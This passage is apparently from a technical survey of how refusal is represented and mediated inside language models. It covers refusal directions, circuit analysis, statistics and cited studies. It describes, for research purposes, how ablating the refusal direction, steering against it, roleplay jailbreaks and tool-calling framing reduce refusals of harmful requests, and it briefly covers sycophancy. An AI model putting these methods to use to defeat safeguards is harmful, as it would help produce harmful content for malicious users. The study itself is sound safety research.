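Y = 5x + 4z − 12

Suppose also that z is normally 2 on the harmless request and 2.25 on the harmful one. The log-odds are then −4 and 2, so the model answers the first request and refuses the second. Removing the direction sets z to 0, which lowers the log-odds on the harmful request to −7, and the model complies. Adding 2 to z on the harmless request raises the log-odds to 4, and the model refuses. Both tests of control succeed. But if we exchange the values of z between the two prompts, the log-odds change by only 1 in each run, out of a total effect of 6, so the other 5 units bypass the direction.

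The control tests change z by at least 2, but the prompts differ in z by only 0.25, so only exchanging z between the prompts measures mediation. Exchanging the rest of the state as well shows how much of the effect lies outside the direction.

### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the standard version of the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They calculated a candidate direction at many places in each model and kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that adversarial suffixes, strings that attackers append to a request, suppress the direction. They did not force any activations in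 those runs, so this suggests that the direction has a role in ordinary refusals, but the evidence is only correlational.

Later studies have repeated the removal result. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

Neither removal nor addition measures a natural indirect effect, although the 2024 title uses the word "mediated", because neither sets the coordinate to the value it takes on a paired prompt. Removal also acts throughout the network, so later layers can't rebuild the signal. Addition shifts the coordinate by the same amount at every token position, including positions where an ordinary harmful request might not raise it. Choosing the candidate that controls refusal best also favours directions that are effective when manipulated, even if the model doesn't normally rely on them to refuse.

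### Restoring one coordinate after damage

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether restoring the coordinate along a refusal direction repairs a damaged refusal. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a direction at a middle layer. Removing the direction at that layer alone lowered the average log-odds of refusal on 64 harmful prompts from 4.943 to −4.064, and removing it at every layer lowered them to −12.642.

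They then used the gradient-based scoring described in the previous section to find the earlier edges that give the coordinate its value. The baseline was again the same harmful prompt without the direction. A connected graph of 699 edges, 0.27% of the candidates, reproduced 98.8% of the difference in the coordinate. For the restoration test, they used the larger set of 3,000 edges described earlier.

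| Condition | Average log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 4.943 |
| Three random sets of edges ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Selected edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Selected edges ablated, complete state restored | 4.943 |

The ablation caused a drop of 14.677 units, and restoring the coordinate recovered 13.833 of them, or 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.7–97.6%). The full-state check on the code, in the last row, gives exactly the ordinary value, as it should.

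In this mediation analysis, the treatment is the intact circuit and the baseline is the damaged one. The 13.833 units are the natural indirect effect of repairing the circuit, with the coordinate as the mediator. The experiment uses no harmless requests. Replacing a harmful request with a harmless one would change many parts of the state besides the coordinate. The damage here should fall mainly on the coordinate, because the researchers selected the edges for setting it and damaged them with values from runs that lacked the direction. It therefore isn't surprising that restoring the coordinate repairs most of the damage. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu describe the result as "circuit-conditional" and do not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

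The experiment also lacks the reverse run, in which the circuit is intact and the coordinate has its damaged value. Removing the direction at the same layer may approximate that run, since it sets the coordinate to zero. Removal reduced refusal by 9.007 units, or 61% of the total effect. If the damaged circuit also leaves the coordinate near zero, this reduction is the total indirect effect, and the interaction is 9.007 − 13.833 = −4.826. The coordinate would then be nearly sufficient for refusal in the damaged model, while the rest of the state could partly replace it in the intact one. If the damage pushes the coordinate well below zero, 9.007 and 13.833 aren't comparable.

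The researchers also traced how steering the model against refusal takes effect after the chosen layer. Full steering reduced refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. Steering through only 8,000 selected edges, 4.1% of the candidates, reduced them to 9.4%. Blocking the steering in those edges returned refusals to 98.4%. The edges therefore transmit nearly all of the steering's effect, but an ordinary refusal might not use the same ones.

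Finally, they joined a circuit before the layer to a circuit after it. The combined circuit had 10,699 edges and was 85.6% faithful, compared with 71.1% for a circuit of the same size found directly between input and output. The model refused 90.6% of harmful prompts when only the combined circuit's edges were intact, and 51.6% when only the direct circuit's edges were. A connected circuit found directly needed about twice as many edges to be equally faithful. Splitting the search at this layer therefore helps, but the first half of the combined circuit passes its complete state to the second half, so this success is not evidence that the coordinate alone is enough.

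### A natural comparison for sycophancy

The same study made the missing comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each question came with one of two instructions, asking for either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic answer. The outcome was the average log-probability per token of a stored sycophantic answer minus that of a stored normal answer. Over 64 questions, it averaged 0.2508 with the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 with the non-sycophantic one, so the total effect was 0.3968.

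In the run with the sycophantic instruction, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu replaced parts of the state at one layer, at every position in the answer, with values from the paired run.

| Part of the state replaced | Drop in the outcome | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 0.118 | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 0.192 | 48.51% |
| Complete state | 0.321 | 80.80% |

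Each row is a total indirect effect. The interaction between the coordinate and the rest of the state is

80.80 − 29.73 − 48.51 = 2.56 percentage points

or about 0.010 on the original scale. Because it is positive, the two parts overlap slightly: the coordinate accounts for 29.73% when the rest of the state keeps its treated value, and for 80.80 − 48.51 = 32.29% when the rest has its baseline value. The researchers warn against adding the separate shares. Here they happen to be nearly additive, and with 64 questions an interaction this small could be due to chance.

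The direction therefore carries less than a third of the natural effect at these positions, whichever way we measure it, and the rest of the state carries more.

Replacing the complete state left 19.20% of the effect because the researchers replaced it only at the answer's positions. Attention heads in later layers could still read the sycophantic instruction from the original states of the instruction and the question. The remaining effect therefore bypasses the answer's state at this layer and doesn't indicate a mistake. The direction might also carry more than 29.73% of the effect, because it could matter at the instruction's own positions. The coordinate accounts for 37% to 40% of the effect that passes through the replaced states.

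Steering along the direction controlled sycophancy much better than these shares suggest, lowering the average score from 80.2 to 38.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. A circuit of 2,998 edges transmitted almost all of this effect, giving a score of 39.4. Reproducing the effect of the natural instructions took a far larger circuit. When only 9,776 edges kept their values from the sycophantic run, the score was 27.4, compared with 82.0 in the full model. On a larger set of questions, about 100,000 edges gave a score of 75.1, compared with 80.5 in the full model. The edge counts are not strictly comparable because the steering circuit covers only the later layers, but the gap is very large.

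In another test, ablating 50 edges cut the score from 80.2 to 45.9, although those edges accounted for only 8.7% of the natural difference in the coordinate. Much of the behaviour evidently depends on something else. We don't know whether the same is true of refusal, because the study did not run the three replacements on paired harmful and harmless requests.

### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

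A refusal direction usually comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so it could represent harm, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by studying the model's mistakes. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes template text after the request, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. At the end of the request, activations therefore seem to group by harm, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model will refuse.

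Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, they measured a different outcome by asking the model whether the request could cause harm and telling it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

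| Request | Unaltered answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm, while the refusal direction pushes the answer towards "No" whatever the request. This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. If adding the refusal direction did make a harmless request seem harmful to the model, the push towards "No" could hide the change.

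A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is not refusing, since refusing would mean declining to answer at all. The reply was that the term "refusal direction" refers to the direction's effect of promoting words that mean refusal, which vary with context. The reply also predicted that, without the two fixed options, the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer.

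Nearly all of this is compatible with a single refusal direction. Recognising harm may be an earlier step that affects the reply through the refusal direction, giving two mediators in sequence with one final bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk while refusal directions are more consistent, as we would expect if several detectors fed one mechanism. An analyst could test this with the three-run procedure for paths, adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request and then repeating the run with the later refusal coordinate held at its original value. If the model stopped refusing, the effect would have passed through that coordinate, whereas continued refusal would mean there was another route.

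The cosine similarity does not settle the question. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similarly low value of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, but such values depend heavily on the prompts. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), the researchers first took a cosine of about 0.1 as a sign that refusal uses a feature separate from harm. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the model's refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts caused much of the apparent separation.

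The harmfulness direction can also reflect something trivial, such as how a request ends. In 71 of the 75 training runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the request's final token explained how far prompts extended along the direction. This could happen if the two sets of prompts used to find the direction tend to end differently, for example one with a full stop and the other with a question mark. When the researchers compared only prompts with the same final token, models trained in the same way still agreed fairly well, so the direction wasn't entirely an artefact.

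### Several directions with nearly the same effect

Models also refuse harmless requests, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

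The directions nevertheless had very similar effects when added. In the balanced set of test prompts, Gemma originally refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the directions raised both rates to at least 92%. The explanations differed, as a direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals about being an AI, while one from dangerous requests produced refusals about harm. Differences in effectiveness are hard to see when both rates are close to 100%, and at lower strengths the directions for harmless categories did act a little more gradually.

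Removing a direction gave less uniform results. On refused prompts pooled from all the categories, it reversed fewer than 20% of refusals in 26 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of the 11 categories reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model.

One shared direction could explain much of this. Suppose each of the 11 directions is an equal mixture of a common direction u and a part of its own, wᵢ, that is perpendicular to u and to all the others:

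vᵢ = 0.71u + 0.71wᵢ

Any two of these have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding any one shifts the model's activations 0.71 units along u, so they all raise refusal alike. If the refusal signal lies entirely along u, removing one direction removes only half of the signal (0.71²), and the model may still refuse. The average of all 11 is much closer to u because their separate parts partly cancel, and removing it removes 92% of the signal. The model would then often still refuse after losing one category's direction but rarely after losing the mixture direction, which is roughly what Joad and colleagues found.

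However, the part the directions share may not be refusal. For 10 of the 11 directions, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts, so any peculiarity of that pool would make the directions more alike. They also report that removing the safety direction almost ended safety refusals, while the same direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in the mixed pool. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two tests differed in some other way. The researchers do not present their interventions as evidence of mediation.

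The single-direction claim originally concerned harmful requests, where the evidence for it is better. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that directions for refusing harmful requests were highly consistent across tasks. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared unsafe requests with questions that models decline for lack of knowledge. Adding the direction for either type of refusal generally increased refusals, and the choice of direction also affected the reason the model gave.

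Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report a result in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that is harder to reconcile with the single-direction account. They trained sets of perpendicular directions so that every mixture with non-negative weights would control refusal, and found sets of up to five in every model they tested. They checked 256 mixtures from each set by removing each one. If one common direction were responsible and lay equally close to all five, its cosine similarity with each would be 0.45, and removing one of the five would take away only 20% of the signal. That would have much effect only if refusal depended very sharply on the signal.

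Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions can still influence each other when an analyst intervenes, and then found directions that were independent by this stricter standard. This is strong evidence that there are several ways to control refusal. But these directions were trained to control refusal, and trained directions can work through pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. An analyst would have to swap the natural values along these directions between paired prompts to find out how many of the directions a normal refusal uses.

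### Sparse features inside the refusal direction

Sparse autoencoders let researchers study smaller parts of a direction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) selected features for seven categories of harm in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They labelled the features common to all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the others as harm features. They then suppressed the harm features and measured the effects later in the prompt.

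| Model | Features suppressed | Drop in refusal-feature activity | Drop in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

"I" is a common first word of a refusal. Each random set was 100 times as large as the set of harm features, so the comparison is strict. It shows that the harm features affect both the refusal features and the reply. But Yeo and colleagues did not restore the refusal features while suppressing the harm features, so we can't tell whether the effect on the reply passes through the refusal features. They also set the harm features to negative values, which sparse features never take in an ordinary run.

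The search began by keeping only the features most similar to the refusal direction, so it could not have found a mechanism unrelated to that direction. This filter also makes the results easy to fit into a single-direction account, in which harm features are triggers and refusal features are parts of the final signal.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found two sets of features in Gemma-2-9B that seem to support different kinds of refusal. The model originally refused every harmful request and every request to reveal its own instructions. Removing one set lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests to 55% but left the rate for instruction requests at 100%. Removing the other set lowered the rate for instruction requests to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing random features had no effect.

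This pattern is hard to explain if both kinds of refusal depend equally on the same features. But there were at most 20 test prompts of each kind, so the change from 100% to 95% could be a single prompt. In many cases where the model stopped refusing, it gave a softer evasion instead. Removing the second set raised the model's compliance rating by only 0.20 on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval that included zero. The features may therefore affect how the model declines more than whether it declines.

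Khindkar and Povarova added the harmfulness direction to requests for the model's instructions. The model usually still refused, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16. They interpret their results as evidence of two separate mechanisms. However, two early detectors that feed a common mechanism could also explain the effects of removing features. Restoring the later refusal coordinate after each removal would help distinguish these explanations.

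Backup features, like the backup name movers in GPT-2, complicate all of these removal tests. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features for refusal, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier features.

In reasoning models, the written chain of thought is another mediator. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared steering with the original reasoning held fixed, with no reasoning, and with reasoning that the model rewrote under steering. Keeping the original reasoning partly counteracted the steering, and letting the model rewrite it restored some of the steering's effect. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers then gave the unsteered model reasoning generated under steering. They concluded that the text and the activations jointly determine refusal. This does not rule out a single direction that influences both.

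### Roleplay that weakens refusal

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this for some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied this behaviour in more detail, using prompts that place a request inside a fictional role. Roleplay reduced the four models' average refusal rates from a range of 41.0–99.4% to a range of 0–10.4%.

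They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and calculated the average difference between their activations. Let r be this difference without roleplay and d the difference with it. The share of the original signal that remains is

(d · r) / (r · r)

which is 1 if the signal along r is unchanged and 0 if it has disappeared. The figures below are for late layers in three models.

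| Position | Roleplay ended the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Just before the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When a roleplay prompt stopped a model from refusing, most of the difference between harmful and benign requests was still present at the request, but little of it remained where the reply begins. These measurements are correlational, and the groups were very uneven: under one roleplay prompt, Llama still refused only 4 of the 457 requests it had refused before. The ordinary prompts for Llama and Qwen also included a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the message probably doesn't explain all of it.

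To test whether the weakened signal matters, Chowdhury, Chang and Li added the missing part of the difference back at the tokens that introduce the reply. In the best cases, the model then refused 100% of the harmful requests it had answered under roleplay. However, they calculated the correction from the same requests they tested it on and searched over many settings, so the rate would probably be lower on new requests.

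A later experiment calculated the changes to activations on one set of requests and tested them on another. The treatment was the presence of one part of the roleplay text. Shifting the activations towards their average when that part was absent restored some refusals in all four models, but it also made the models refuse benign requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A change that makes a model refuse nearly everything will also restore refusals of harmful requests, whether or not it repairs the original mechanism.

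The exact replacements in Llama are closer to a mediation analysis. For each of 258 harmful requests, the researchers gave three attention heads the outputs they had when that part of the roleplay text was absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6–62.6), which is the total indirect effect. In the reverse test, they left the text out and gave the heads the outputs they had when it was present. Compliance rose by 20.5 points, which is the natural indirect effect. The difference between the two effects, 35.7 points, is the interaction. The heads affect compliance far more when the rest of the model is also processing that part of the roleplay, though some of the difference may come from measuring in percentages. Earlier analyses had already used 230 of the 258 requests, so this is a weaker check than a test on new prompts.

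The heads therefore mediate part of the roleplay's effect. Chowdhury, Chang and Li note that this doesn't show that they act through the weakened harm signal. To test that, an analyst would replace the heads' outputs again while holding the harm signal before the reply at its roleplay value. If harmful compliance then stayed high, the heads would be working through the signal.

Developers may be able to use these directions before anyone has settled how much of the refusal signal they carry. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports improved safety without a loss of general ability. Such a method depends on the directions reliably influencing refusal, but it could work even if they carry only part of the signal in a model without this training.

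## Controls, uncertainty and transfer to new prompts

Patching gives a head's exact effect for one pair of prompts. An analyst usually wants the head's average effect over all the requests a model might receive, and must estimate it from a sample. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose none of them affects refusal on average, although each has small positive and negative effects on individual pairs. If the analyst tests every head at the 5% significance level, about 51 (1,024 × 0.05) will appear significant by chance.

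The top scores will also be too high. Suppose every head's true average effect is zero and each head's average score has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of 1,024 independent scores is typically about 3.2 standard errors above zero, so the top head will score about 0.32. Some inflation remains even when a few heads do matter, because a head is more likely to reach the top if sampling error raises its score.

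Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of heads gives a stricter threshold of about 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. But the heads that pass still have inflated scores, and correcting those scores requires new prompts. The analyst should choose heads on one set of prompts, settle details such as the number of heads on a second, and use a third only once, to measure the final effect. If the analyst changes the heads after seeing the results on the third set, a fourth is needed to measure the effect again.

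The analyst should split the prompts by request, because a test set that contains rewordings of the selection prompts is too easy. To claim that a result holds for new kinds of request, the analyst should hold out whole templates or categories of harm. If prompts are scarce, the analyst can use all of them through cross-fitting, which means choosing heads on one half and measuring them on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

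### What each control rules out

An effect that repeats on new prompts may still not be specific to the selected heads, since removing any 16 heads might disrupt refusal. The usual control removes random heads from the same layers. Most random heads contribute little to the output, however, so the control heads should also match the selected heads in the size of their contribution. If removing the selected heads still has a larger effect, layer and contribution size alone can't explain the difference. One random set may be unusual, so it is better to draw many. If the selected set were also a random draw, it would have a 1% chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 other sets.

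For a direction, the equivalent control is a set of random directions of equal length, which rules out the size of the intervention as the explanation. This control is weak, though, because most random directions may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is the difference between the average activations on two groups of harmless requests, such as cooking and travel, scaled to the same length.

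Tests of ordinary abilities can rule out general damage to the model. In one experiment in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steering a version of Qwen3-8B towards refusal cut harmful replies to jailbreak prompts from 32.8% to 5.6%. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 30.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Damage to the model could therefore explain much of the apparent gain in safety. In another experiment, a Llama model only repeated the word "I", which a search for refusal phrases might count as a refusal.

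### Intervals from whole prompt pairs

A confidence interval shows how much an average might change with a different sample of prompts. The bootstrap estimates it by resampling the prompts already in hand. For n pairs of prompts:

1. Draw n pairs at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each pair drawn, keep all four outcomes together, along with every rewording, sampled reply and token that belongs to the pair.
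3. Recompute the average total effect, both indirect effects, the interaction and any ratios.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Tokens can't be resampled one by one because tokens in the same reply are not independent. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry", most of what follows is predictable. If each reply has k tokens, and the scores of two tokens from the same reply have a correlation of ρ, then

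effective number of observations = number of tokens / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With 50 replies of 40 tokens each and a correlation of 0.5 between tokens in the same reply, the 2,000 tokens carry about as much information as 98 independent observations. Treating them as 2,000 independent observations makes the reported interval about 4.5 times too narrow. The same problem arises when several replies answer the same request.

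The analyst has to repeat the selection in every resample to find out whether another sample would have led to the same choice of head, because the interval for a chosen head does not measure this. Neither the interval nor the repeated selection covers kinds of prompt that are missing from the original sample.

### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability on three simple language tasks. They computed exact effects for individual edges in GPT-2 small. Their "natural indirect effect" is the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to the real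 differences between prompts.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts for each task and model, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit from each sample. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either, was 0.561. For circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average overlap of 0.8 before a paper calls it stable.

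Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.799, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. Some of the circuits were also very small and inaccurate. Across different search settings in one Llama model, the circuits for the naming task had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. In circuits this small, replacing one edge changes the overlap a lot.

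Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a much larger effect of rephrasing in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits from templates in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one case, a circuit encouraged plural verbs on one sentence, but when they patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

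CEAP reduces the variation between samples from the same template by changing how EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's whole change by an average gradient, whereas CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the blending, when its gradient is 0, and then stays at 1 while its gradient is 2. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 1 = 1. CEAP gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0, because the activation never changed while the outcome was sensitive to it. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much across samples as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

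Wu, Tonin and Cevher also examined why a circuit that is faithful on average can have a very large error on a single prompt. On one prompt, the error was 0.267 of the total effect with 31 edges but about 80 times the total effect with a larger circuit. Such large errors mostly occurred where the total effect was close to zero, which also makes the proportion mediated very large. Before dividing by the total effect, the error tended to be smaller on those prompts.

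Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and must then produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

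Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests found different circuits with different functions in those models. The researchers also found that some evaluations are too lenient. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

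Changing how common a word is alters a prompt much less than changing its template, so these results don't refute Wu, Tonin and Cevher. The results do show that overlap is the wrong test of whether two circuits work in the same way. A better test for refusal would be to find a circuit on direct requests, then measure both its faithfulness and the effect of removing it when the prompts are questions, stories or in other languages. None of these three studies examined refusal.

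### The same request in conversation and through tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, compared how models handle the same harmful requests in conversation and through software tools, such as a function that sends an email. "Mediation" in the title refers to delivery through tools, not to the statistical method. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The intervals below come from resampling whole requests, each with three wordings and eight replies per wording.

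| Model | Refusals in conversation | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to use tools | Total drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 43.4 (32.9–53.8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 67.3 (56.9–77.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 84.4 (77.5–90.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 28.4 (20.6–37.1) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 27.1 (18.8–35.5) |
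| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 15.5 (8.4–23.3) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 27.3 (18.8–36.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 20.4 (12.6–28.5) |

A system prompt describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect without tools, so the drop comes mainly from the tools and the instruction to use them. Part of the drop may come from scoring, since a language model judged the conversational replies while a program checked for tool calls. In conversation, the models also refused 23% to 61% of the benchmark's harmless requests, so some of those refusals were not responses to harm. The drop also appeared in a second test about disclosing private information for every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the interval included zero.

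The models still represented harm when using tools. A direction fitted on conversations separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913. Readings along the harm direction were lower in the tool versions of most requests. Rodríguez and colleagues compared this shift with the shifts along 400 random directions, adjusting for how much activations vary along each one. The harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles, so its shift was typical of a random direction and does not show that tools make requests seem less harmful to the model.

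They then looked for components that carry the harm signal more in one channel than in the other. In four late layers, they calculated how much each MLP neuron adds to the harm direction on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. They selected the neurons with the largest excess in each channel, and selected attention heads separately. They then set the selected components to their average values on harmless requests and measured the change in the harm reading near the end of the network. This approximates a total indirect effect, but the outcome is the harm reading, not refusal.

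The table compares the reduction from a channel's own components with the reductions from the other channel's components and from a random set. Each figure is the average difference across requests divided by its standard deviation. Positive values mean the channel's own components had the larger effect. Each cell lists the figure for tools first, then the figure for conversation.

| Model | 8,000 neurons: own vs other | 8,000 neurons: own vs random | 4 heads: own vs other | 4 heads: own vs random |
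|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31, 1.55 | 0.78, 1.68 | 1.11, 0.97 | 0.74, 1.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.03, 1.96 | 2.21, 1.93 | 1.58, −1.56 | 1.60, −1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.04, 2.48 | 1.14, 2.54 | −0.87, 2.33 | −0.24, 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.58, 1.59 | 1.53, 1.58 | −0.66, 1.45 | −0.16, 1.34 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.71, 1.83 | 0.98, 1.93 | 0.61, −1.48 | 0.75, −1.25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.57, 0.73 | 1.05, 1.18 | 1.20, 0.15 | 1.17, −0.14 |
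| Gemma-4-31B | 1.45, 1.09 | 1.44, 1.40 | 0.99, 1.02 | −0.19, −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.10, 0.17 | 0.33, −0.62 | 0.89, −0.83 | 0.40, −0.71 |

The neurons behaved as predicted in all seven dense models, which use the whole network for every token, but not in gpt-oss-20b, which activates only part of the network for each token. Results for the heads were inconsistent. Rodríguez and colleagues compared sets of 4 and 16 heads with random heads in both channels, making 28 comparisons across the dense models. Random heads did clearly better than the selected heads in 6 of these, all with sets of 4. Backup heads may have hidden some of the effects, but the experiment gives little reason to think that each channel has its own harm heads.

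The evidence for separate neurons is better, partly because the researchers used cross-fitting, choosing neurons on half of the requests and testing them on the other half. However, for their random control they drew only one set of neurons of each size, and they matched it to the tool neurons, not the conversation neurons. They also matched contributions only to the nearest tenth of the distribution, so the selected neurons may still have contributed more than the random ones. Because the figures are divided by the standard deviation, a small but very consistent reduction can produce a large figure.

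When the harm reading was the same, the models refused tool requests less often than conversational ones. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools change how a model turns recognition of harm into refusal. This conclusion fits the refusal rates, but the researchers didn't test whether the selected neurons cause the difference. To test this, an analyst could treat the tool version of a request as the treatment and the conversational version as the baseline, swap the neurons' values at the last position before the reply, and measure refusal.

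### How training changes where refusal is found

A circuit found in one model may not transfer to a differently trained version of the same model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained three base models in three ways: on example replies, on replies preceded by reasoning about safety, and by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It then copied activations from harmless runs into harmful ones, and ranked heads and MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects. The table gives the top component in each model. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation between the original ranking and the rankings from 1,000 resamples of the prompt pairs.

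| Model | Example replies | Replies with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head in layer 30 (0.75) | MLP in layer 31 (0.81) | MLP in layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP in layer 40 (0.45) | MLP in layer 39 (0.93) | MLP in layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP in layer 32 (0.79) | MLP in layer 31 (0.90) | MLP in layer 32 (0.87) |

In Llama, the top component after training on example replies was a head that opposed refusal. After training with reasoning, an MLP that supported refusal became much more important. In Qwen, the top component was always an MLP, but it opposed refusal after training with reasoning and supported it after preference optimisation. In Gemma, two of the rankings were so unstable that the exact order means little, probably because many components had similar effects.

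The paper attributes these differences to the training method, but the data differed too. Preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000 in a different mixture. Each combination also had only one trained model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the results. The same 256 prompt pairs were used to choose the components and to measure their effects, so the largest effects are probably somewhat inflated.

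### Locating a behaviour and repairing it

Developers might hope to repair a behaviour by editing the component that mediates it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore patching described earlier, and added the noise to the subject of the sentence. For each of 652 facts, they compared the effects of restoring different layers with how well the model learned a false replacement when they edited a single MLP layer.

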